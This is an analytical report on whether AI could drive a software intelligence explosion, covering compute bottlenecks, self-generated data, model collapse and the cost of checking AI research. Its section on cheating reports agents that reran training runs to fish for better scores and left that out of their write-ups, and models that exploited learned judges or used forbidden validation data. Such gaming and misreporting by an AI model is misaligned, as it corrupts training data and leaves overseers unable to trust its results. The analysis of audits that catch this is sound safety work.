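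This discount may be too large. The AlexNet study holds ability fixed, so the training runs it follows use less computation with each improvement. In a software intelligence explosion, computation would stay roughly constant while ability rose.

In September 2026, Forethought suggested that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r and "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Forethought counts this as a compute bottleneck because it would occur no matter how much good data a company had.

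Forethought's middle estimate of 1.2 already includes the 9/16 discount, so halving it would be a mistake. Replacing 9/16 with one-half in the original calculation gives an r of about 1.05, barely enough for acceleration. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 don't include the discount, and halving them gives 0.6 to 0.95.

Scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Larger computers may let researchers discover methods that show no benefit in smaller runs. If full automation arrives when companies have far more computing power than today, AI researchers might find many such methods that nobody has had the hardware to explore. Past progress at 10^18 operations would then be a poor guide to future progress.

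### How large a share would prevent acceleration?

Suppose that a share s of past software doublings came from human data that stops improving at full automation, while all other progress continues as before. This lowers r to r(1 − s), so progress accelerates only if

s < 1 − 1/r

The table applies this to four values of r: Forethought's middle estimate, the figure Chan and colleagues used, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central range, and the top of Forethought's range.

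| r before the loss | Largest share that still allows acceleration | r if the share is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 0.4 |
| 1.39 | 28% | 0.46 |
| 1.9 | 47% | 0.63 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 1.2 |

If s were as high as the two-thirds that Patel and Han's results suggest for data, only the highest value of r would still allow acceleration. But their figure is probably too high an estimate of s. Most of the datasets they tested are different selections from the same web archive, so much of the gain came from researchers choosing better among existing pages. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers could do this too, by training models on different selections and comparing the results. However, the gains from choosing better pages are limited if the archive stays fixed.

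The threshold also applies better to some estimates of r than to others. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 starts from image classifiers, and the Epoch AI study behind it estimated the contributions of algorithms and data separately, so the 1.2 may include less progress from data than an estimate based on language models would. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 is for language models, so its threshold of 47 per cent is more relevant.

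The calculation's largest omission is self-generated data. If it replaced a fraction q of the lost gains, r would become

r × (1 − s(1 − q))

If s were two-thirds, self-generated data would have to replace more than 75 per cent of the lost gains for software progress to accelerate with r at 1.2, but only about 29 per cent with r at 1.9. Some replacement is already happening. The best of the three datasets in Nvidia's comparison includes web text that a language model had rewritten. *Physics of Language Models* suggests why this helps. In earlier experiments, a model often couldn't answer a question about a fact it had read 100 times in the same words, but could after reading it in varied wordings.

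The formula also assumes that losing human data reduces the number of doublings from every later round of research. Forethought instead expects a one-time slowdown, which would leave r unchanged. A company could also move researchers from data to algorithms. That would speed up work on algorithms once, but each further doubling of effort would still produce as many doublings as before.

### What experiments could add

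Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data cannot settle whether r is above 1. The researchers in a subfield are hard to count, and figures from a single company leave out the academic research it builds on. The only growth rate available for software is an average, so they have to assume that progress was steady.

One of their own calculations shows how much depends on these choices. It uses continuous annual growth rates at OpenAI since 2022: 1.3 for spending on computing power and 0.85 for staff. Software efficiency grew at 1.1, or about threefold a year. With a weight of about two-thirds on computing power,

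r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If software efficiency instead rose tenfold a year, as Epoch AI later guessed, the 1.1 would become 2.3 and r would be about 2. But these values apply to a company whose computing power is also growing. If computing power for experiments stayed fixed, only the one-third weight on labour would count, and the two values of r would fall to about 0.3 and 0.7.

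Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. One would vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much each contributes, as Patel and Han have since done on a small scale. Another would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much progress they make. A third would test whether methods developed in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations could run the third at full scale, because that would require the computing power of a leading AI company.

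Patel and Han want their comparison repeated with larger models. They also suggest testing whether models gain more from a small, high-quality dataset when it is expanded with synthetic text or when they train on it several times. That would help estimate q for pre-training. Post-training is harder for outsiders to study because companies publish little about the computation they use for it.

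## When training on a model's own output helps and when it degrades the model

A model trained only on its own typical output has nothing better to learn from, and it gets worse over many rounds. It can improve if extra computation produces better answers than usual and an external check identifies them.

The simplest version of this loop has a model attempt each problem many times. A verifier picks out the correct attempts, training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like them, and the improved model starts again. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem on 10 per cent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

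1 − (1 − 0.1)^k

If a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of independent attempts, it has an 81 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. A company can therefore collect correct solutions to most problems of this kind, even though the model usually gets them wrong. If the model never succeeds, more attempts produce no correct solutions to train on.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

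Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version of the loop expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves instantly. A slower search program, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations before it chooses. Each round has four steps:

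1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, typically with 10,000 simulations, and records how often it explored each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those frequencies.
4. The new apprentice steers the expert's search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

Without the fourth step, the apprentice could only catch up with its teacher. A network trained on plain search won 87 of 162 games against it, so the two were about equal. But when the same network guided the search, the combination beat plain search in 97 per cent of games. Plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent. Apprentices from later rounds comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds without doing any search.

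Anthony and colleagues trained a new apprentice network from scratch in each round. Progress carried over through the data and the improved search. They found that collecting 24,300 moves per round and reusing earlier moves worked much better than collecting 243,000 new moves per round, because improvements reached the expert sooner.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a similar loop to chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese form of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, starts with random weights and no human games. Its network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Before each move, a search of 800 simulations turns p into better probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules give the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a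 draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss improves the network's prediction of the game's result, the second shifts its initial move probabilities towards those the search produced, and the third keeps the weights, θ, small. AlphaZero updates one network continually, so each improvement affects the next games almost immediately.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
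|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Program to beat | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Time needed to overtake it | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |

These short times required a lot of hardware. While 64 chips trained the network, 5,000 chips of an older type generated games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. DeepMind (2018) later reported a longer match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

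### Language models that learn from their own attempts

Of the tasks language models are trained on, formal mathematics is the most like a board game. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that adapts AlphaZero's training loop to Lean.

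AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs. It also needed a supply of problems, because mathematics has no equivalent of the starting position from which a chess program can reach every other position. A language model therefore translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements. Even mistranslated problems were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

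The main phase took about 80,000 chip-days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it achieved a silver-medal score. AlphaProof could also generate variants of a hard problem and train on them before retrying the original. This raised its success rate on two sets of difficult problems by 15 percentage points compared with a long search. By the end of training, AlphaProof had settled most of its 80 million statements, so further progress would probably have required harder ones.

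The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simpler method without a search tree. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it trained a model called R1-Zero from an existing base model, without showing it any worked solutions. For each question, R1-Zero made 16 attempts. A simple program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests. Each attempt then received a score relative to the others:

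score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer gets a reward of 1, each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them.

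R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 questions. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

DeepSeek then built the full R1 model in several stages. After a round of reinforcement learning, it selected the best of the model's own outputs, mixed them with other material and fine-tuned on the mix. The mix contained about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models, which outperformed their original versions.

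Self-generated data can outlast the model that produced it. A company training a new architecture from scratch can reuse its current model's checked attempts instead of repeating the trial and error. But those attempts only contain what the old model managed to do, so the new model would need new ones to go further.

AlphaProof and R1-Zero both relied on people for problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement by having one model both invent and solve programming tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The model must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the programs in Python provides the correct answers.

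The model earns a reward for inventing a task equal to

1 − success rate

The model earns nothing for writing a task if its own attempts at that task always succeed or always fail. Otherwise, the reward is one minus its success rate, so a task it solves one time in ten earns 0.9 and one it solves half the time earns 0.5. This keeps the tasks hard but possible. Each time the model writes a task, it also sees some earlier ones, with an instruction to produce something different.

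| Starting model | Coding score, before and after | Mathematics score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

The mathematics scores rose more than the coding scores, although all the training tasks were programs. Zhao and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4 overall, against 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. But that rival started from a general-purpose Qwen model, and Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8 from the same starting point. The invented tasks came close to replacing 57,000 human-written ones, but the lead depended on starting with a model that was already good at programming.

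The "zero" in the name also refers only to this last stage of training, since all of these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. The results show that self-generated data can replace human solutions, and sometimes human problems, in fields where a program can check the answer. Chan and colleagues write that more recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on the same approach.

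### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether training a model on its own output can give it new abilities. Some think it only "sharpens" the model, making it produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally.

One way to test whether training lets a model solve new problems is to give the original model many more attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise its success rate on the first attempt to 90 per cent without enabling it to solve any new problems. R1-Zero's score measures accuracy on one attempt, so the rise in that score doesn't show whether the model can solve problems that the original couldn't.

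The Absolute Zero results fit sharpening fairly well. The weakest starting model gained least, as one would expect if training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. But larger models may also be better at learning new things, so the results aren't decisive.

AlphaProof provides better evidence of new ability. Its final version solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach this level even with far more search. In Hex, too, the later apprentices beat experts that used search.

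The distinction is also less sharp than it looks. Given unlimited attempts, a program that typed at random would eventually find every proof, so the test only makes sense for a practical number of attempts. Better reliability on short steps can also make long tasks practical for the first time. Suppose a research task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. It completes the task about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises its per-step reliability to 95 per cent, it completes the task 36 per cent of the time. Those successes can then become training data for longer tasks.

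For a software intelligence explosion, the question is how far a model can improve by training on its own output before it needs a new base model. If this training mainly sharpens abilities the base model already has, the gains from each base model are limited, and further progress would depend on retraining.

### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output without any selection degrades the model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied chains of models in which each learns from the output of the one before. They found that the models first lose rare kinds of data and later produce output that has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They call this model collapse.

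Rare events disappear because every sample is finite. If an event makes up one in a thousand examples, a sample of a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If it is missing, a model that reproduces the sample perfectly will never generate the event, and neither will any of its successors.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that. Later generations became worse at predicting the original articles and made errors that the first model would never have made. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. These experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI-written text in general, because the researchers didn't filter the output and used a generation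 method that favoured the most likely continuations, which by itself reduces variety.

The simplest example is a bell curve. Suppose that a model consists of just an average and a variance, σ². Draw n numbers from it, and fit a new bell curve by taking their average, x̄, and their variance around that average:

new variance = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The numbers lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, because x̄ moves with them. The expected value of the sum is therefore (n − 1)σ² instead of nσ², and the expected new variance is

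σ² × (1 − 1/n)

After t generations, the curve's expected variance is σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t, where σ² is the original variance and n is the sample size. With samples of 100, it halves about every 69 generations. The average also drifts, since each sample's average differs slightly from the one before. Eventually the curve shrinks to a single point, typically about as far from the original average as one random draw from the original curve.

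Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the shrinkage, and Shumailov and colleagues do this in their theorem. The expected variance then stays the same, but the curve still collapses. Chance raises the variance in some generations and lowers it in others, and the falls outweigh the rises when multiplied together. A few chains of generations reach very large variances by chance, which keeps the average up, while the variance in almost all the others shrinks towards zero.

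### Keeping the old data

Collapse depends on throwing old data away. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, cites work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which models avoided collapse as long as real data kept accumulating fast enough. In the bell-curve example, it is enough to keep the original sample and every later one. If each new curve is fitted to the whole collection, the expected variance in generation t falls by a factor of only

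1 − 1/(n × t²)

These reductions become small so quickly that their combined effect is limited. The table compares the two methods for samples of 100.

| Generation | Variance left if each sample replaces the last | Variance left if samples accumulate | Real data's share of the accumulated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% | 0.2% |

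The variance never falls much below 98.4 per cent on average, however long the chain becomes. The accumulated data prevent decline but don't produce improvement, because nothing in the process selects better numbers.

Adding a verifier changes this. Suppose higher numbers are better, and the verifier keeps the top half of a very large sample before each new fit. The average rises by 0.8 standard deviations in the first generation. But the selected numbers are also more alike, so the standard deviation falls by 40 per cent, and the next increase is 40 per cent smaller. The increases add up to about two of the original standard deviations, and then progress stops because the numbers no longer vary.

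Even with a perfect verifier, the loop therefore needs a source of new variety to keep improving. AlphaZero adds random noise to its choice of moves for this reason, and Absolute Zero prompts its model for tasks that differ from earlier ones. A neural network can also do better than a bell curve, because learning from one success may let it produce attempts unlike any it has made before.

### Does self-improvement have to fail?

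Zenil argues that an AI system cannot improve without limit by training on its own output. Let P be the distribution of real data, Qₜ the distribution that the model produces in generation t, and αₜ the share of training signal that comes from outside the model. The next model learns from the mixture

αₜ × P + (1 − αₜ) × Qₜ

Under Zenil's theorem, if αₜ shrinks to zero, the model loses variety and drifts away from P, much as the bell curve does. If αₜ stays above a fixed positive level, an ideal model converges to P. Since an intelligence explosion would involve increasingly autonomous AI, Zenil concludes that αₜ would shrink and the models would degrade.

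Zenil's definition of outside signal includes fresh human data, feedback from an environment, simulation results, and outputs that an external verifier has checked. By that definition, AlphaZero's training signal came from outside throughout, because the rules of the game determined every result. An AI research system that ran its own experiments could likewise receive plenty of outside signal, so working without humans does not in itself make αₜ shrink.

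So the theorem does not apply to a loop with tests, as Zenil acknowledges in the paper's conclusion. It also doesn't show that such a loop would succeed. The best outcome in Zenil's equations is a model that matches P, the data people already have. The equations can't represent a model that becomes better than its data, so they can't be used to predict how far a loop with tests could go.

Even without tests, the theorem doesn't cover every case in which the share of real data falls to zero. In the bell-curve example with accumulated samples, that share falls to zero, but the curve keeps almost all its variance and its average hardly moves. Zenil's equations exclude this case because in them each model learns only from its immediate predecessor and fresh data.

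Zenil also argues, correctly, that a model cannot gain information about the world from its own output, but a model can become more capable without new information. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, but a player still has to work it out. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts, although the attempts contained no outside information. Training on such answers could improve a model until its attempts agreed with one another, but the errors they shared would remain.

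Elsewhere in the paper, Zenil claims more plausibly that verifiers work only in fields such as games and programming, where the truth can be built into a formal system. In open-ended fields, Zenil expects a learned judge to degrade along with the model, and a fixed test to have flaws the model could exploit. The theorem does not prove this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the definition that counts checked outputs as outside signal. But DeepSeek's experience supports the concern. It avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit them during long training runs. It had no alternative for general helpfulness, so it used them there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

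Models are also unreliable judges of their own work. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a model that revises its own text usually stops improving after a few rounds. It often fails to correct an error even when told where the error is, and its reflections can reinforce a false belief. In practice, a loop with tests therefore depends on how good the tests are and whether they stay good as the model gets better at passing them.

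### How much AI research resembles a board game

AlphaZero had fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner. These advantages are rare outside games, though AI research has each of them in part.

The value of a training method can depend on scale, and there are no fixed rules for where it changes. In chess, by contrast, the rules are the same in every game and at every level of play. AI research is still more predictable than most sciences, because a computer runs the same program in the same way, or nearly the same way, each time.

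AlphaZero's simulator was perfect because the rules of a game determine exactly what follows from every move. It was also fast, completing the 800 simulations for a chess move in 40 milliseconds. An AI system doing AI research can run the real experiment on a computer, so it doesn't need a simulator in the same sense. Chan and colleagues consider this an important advantage over fields such as biology, where feedback from the physical world is often slower, noisier or more expensive. But the experiments that matter most are large training runs, and a company can't carry out millions of those, so it has to use small experiments as an imperfect simulator of large ones.

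Some research tasks have a clear winner, such as the faster of two versions of a program, or the training method that reaches the same loss with less computation. It is much harder to judge which of two research directions is more promising, or whether a new model is better overall when it gains on some tests and loses on others. How much of AI research produces results that a program can score is a separate question.

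Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength, so its training never became too easy or too hard. Research has no such opponent. Absolute Zero's reward for tasks of the right difficulty is meant to fill that role, but it only measures whether a task is hard for the model. A loop for AI research would also have to measure whether solving the task improves the next model.

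## How cheaply AI research work can be checked

A model can train on its own attempts at AI research only if a verifier can separate the good attempts from the bad ones. Those who expect this to work on a large scale rely on four premises:

1. AI research is digital, so an AI system can run its own experiments.
2. Many results have a score, such as the running time of a program or the loss of a trained model.
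3. An AI company has full access to the setting in which its AI researchers work. If they do a task badly, the company can study exactly what went wrong.
4. It is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, partly because it is digital, has many clear measures of success and leaves records that the companies already hold. Forethought adds that AI could spend a long time preparing careful demonstrations, write tests and grading criteria, and design training environments for tasks that automated researchers do badly. Human experts could help with all of this early in an intelligence explosion.

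Only some AI research tasks have scores and easy checks, even though AI research is digital and a company can observe its own AI researchers. Forethought itself notes that there is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research taste.

### The cost of one check

Suppose a company sets aside 100,000 H100 chips for 30 days to score attempts at research tasks. The number of attempts it can score depends on the kind of task.

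| Research task | What one check takes | Checks in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Making code run faster on chips | One minute on one chip | 4.3 billion |
| Small training experiments | 40 hours on one chip | 1.8 million |
| Methods that matter only at large scale | A run of 10^26 operations, or 29 days on all the chips | 1 |
| Choosing a research direction | Months of further work, and sometimes no clear answer | Not set by the number of chips |

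With code, a test program confirms that the output is right, and a clock measures the speed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs in this way. A language model proposes them, and an automatic evaluator scores each one. It has found improvements on mathematical and computing tasks, according to a survey of such systems by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

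Work that looks easy to score can still be hard to do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks from its staff without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The speed of such code is easy to measure, though a company may need much longer to find out whether it works reliably in a large system.

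These rates may reflect changes in what researchers delegate as well as improvements in the agents. They may also overrepresent tasks with clear outcomes. An earlier version of the analysis, which OpenAI published in September, used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that version needed at least one human intervention.

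Small training experiments take hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose and interpret them on eight new research problems, including selecting pre-training data. The model under test designed each experiment and drew conclusions from the result, while the same second AI system wrote the code in every run. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37) and costing about a thirtieth as much.

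Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures model, the probability of an explosion driven by research taste alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this substitution naive. They chose problems with quick, easily checked results, so the calculation assumes that skill on those problems carries over to research whose results are slow or hard to check.

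For methods that matter only at large scale, a company has to rely mostly on extrapolation from small runs. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but may learn little from them about what works at the largest scales. The extrapolations are also more likely to underestimate these methods than to overestimate them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so a verifier that used only small runs would have undervalued the Transformer. A model trained on that verifier's scores would learn to pass over methods whose advantage grows with scale.

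Choosing a research direction is harder still to score, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right, and a direction that nobody pursues never produces a result. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from six language models with the work that human research communities went on to do. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the AI agents fell well short of the humans. They could often find the right general direction but were worse at turning it into a concrete approach, and groups of agents up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human level. This measure would count a proposal as a miss even if it were better than anything humans tried. Other researchers have used how quickly a paper gathers citations, according to *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026). Citations take time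 to accumulate and partly measure popularity.

Expert opinion is quicker but unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second review would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

### Two tests of whole research projects

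In 2026, two groups of researchers each gave AI agents a complete research project instead of a single step. Only one of the projects had a score.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the scored project, which Epoch AI ran. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen it or had internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. This fell to 15 per cent after Epoch AI adjusted for the method's slower training and excluded gains outside the scope of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

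The models had a score to aim for throughout, but a score is useful only once a model has found something good to score. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training, but both still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best of all the models by partly copying the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to copy it and gave up after several failed experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues studied projects without a score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

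The agents had done all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way. Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, to train a model to avoid these failures, a company would need examples that show when a hypothesis deserves more work after a disappointing first test. The authors could judge this because they had spent months on the same questions.

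How much this matters for an explosion depends on how much of the work at a leading AI company is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most of it is improving well-defined scores, easy checks could supply most of the training data. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", but also said that agents had helped to generate key insights for pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra.

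A company would also need few expensive checks if skills learned on tasks that are cheap to check carried over to the rest of research. Forethought considers such generalisation still fairly limited. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that work whose answers are harder to check may have sped up less.

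### How cheating gets into the data

Training a model on outputs that pass a flawed verifier teaches it to exploit the flaws. For example, when Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress in Epoch AI's project, they repeated almost identical training runs until one gave a better result by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result by hand.

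This trick works against any verifier that accepts the best score. Suppose that a new method is no better than the old one and that scores vary by chance. If a model runs the new method ten times and the old one once, the highest of the 11 scores is equally likely to come from any run, so the new method appears to win with a probability of 10/11, or 91 per cent. A company that trained on such results would teach the next model that the new method is better and that repeating runs to get a higher score is good research. It could catch the error by running the apparent winner again, but every check would then require more runs.

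Cheating can also spread from one round of training to the next. Suppose that cheats always pass the test, that honest attempts pass with probability h, and that each new model reproduces the mix of attempts that passed. Then

odds of cheating after t rounds = initial odds × (1/h)^t

If 1 per cent of attempts are cheats at first and h is 20 per cent, cheats make up 5 per cent of attempts after one round, 20 per cent after two and 86 per cent after four. On a harder problem, where h is 2 per cent, they reach 96 per cent after two rounds. Cheats have the largest advantage on hard problems, which are also the problems a model can learn the most from.

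The usual defence is an audit. If a share m of cheats escapes the audit and a share h of honest attempts passes, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by m/h, so cheating declines only if m is smaller than h. To reduce cheating, the audit must catch more than 80 per cent of cheats when 20 per cent of honest attempts pass, and more than 98 per cent when 2 per cent pass.

Jaffe and Sherburn's precautions illustrate what a good audit involves. They hid the final test scores from the model being tested, had another AI system examine the complete record of every run, and confirmed each suspected case by hand. The auditor flagged none of the official results from four leading models, which could mean either that those models didn't cheat or that the auditor missed it. The most common violation across the whole study was training on data reserved for validation, which every task forbade. An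 auditor can find that in the logs, but it would have more trouble recognising a biased choice of examples or an exaggerated claim of novelty.

### Rubrics, AI judges and past experiments

Where no test exists, a company can grade work with a rubric. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used rubrics to grade AI models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average against the standard Epoch AI expects of people. Rubrics can therefore cover open-ended work, but Hong and colleagues found that such evaluations take more effort than most standard benchmarks. Forethought suggests that AI could write the rubrics. That would save labour, but a model with poor research judgement would probably write poor rubrics for research judgement.

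Comparisons with people also become expensive as tasks get longer. Having two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We’re actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. A company needs such comparisons to find out whether its AI researchers have overtaken its human ones, though it can reward a model's attempts without them.

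AI judges are cheaper than human experts. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which rejected them in all 15 rounds of revision and made many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. Models may therefore be better at judging research than at doing it, as a training loop requires. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Such a reviewer would be useless for training because it would give every attempt the same score.

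The agents' use of other AI reviewers was less encouraging. In their final reports, both gave too much weight to the most lenient one, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on that reviewer alone. If a company rewarded a model for writing papers that passed it, the reward would do little to improve the papers beyond that point.

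A company's own checks can miss serious errors too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Many of the proofs in the collection had formal versions, which a computer can check, but most AI research has no equivalent.

A company can train a model on past experiments to predict the results of new ones, instead of asking a judge for an opinion. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models had to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including o3, did no better than chance. A system built for the task was right 63.6 per cent of the time in one test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research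 Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembles 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results from 724 public leaderboards, so a lot of material for this kind of training already exists.

A company's own experiments are a richer source. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 records of experiments, which took over 171,000 H100-hours in total, or about 66 H100-hours each. Knowledge drawn from these records made models better at ranking untried changes, raising the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. When the models used their predictions to decide which experiments to run, the best improvement they found was 15.8 per cent larger, or 11.6 per cent larger when the knowledge came from other kinds of experiment.

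These predictions are too inaccurate to replace the experiments. A system that is right 63.6 per cent of the time would mislabel more than a third of the pairs it judged. It is more useful for choosing which experiments to run, because those experiments then supply correct labels that the next predictor can learn from. AI researchers would therefore produce data on research judgement by doing research.

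However, the records would be biased if they contained results only for experiments the AI researchers had chosen. *rTaste* (2026) avoids this by running every experiment its agents propose, including those they would have rejected, and comparing the results with the agents' predictions. A company could do the same for small experiments, but for large training runs it would have to learn from the few it chose to run.

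## What generating data costs in computing power and time

Even when checking an attempt takes little computing power or time, an AI system has to produce the attempt first. If the amount of hardware is fixed, chips used for this can't run experiments or train the next model at the same time. Long attempts also take time, and extra chips don't always make them faster.

### The cost of a token

To produce a token, a language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. If a company generates g tokens for each one it keeps, then

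generation cost / training cost = 2g / 6 = g / 3

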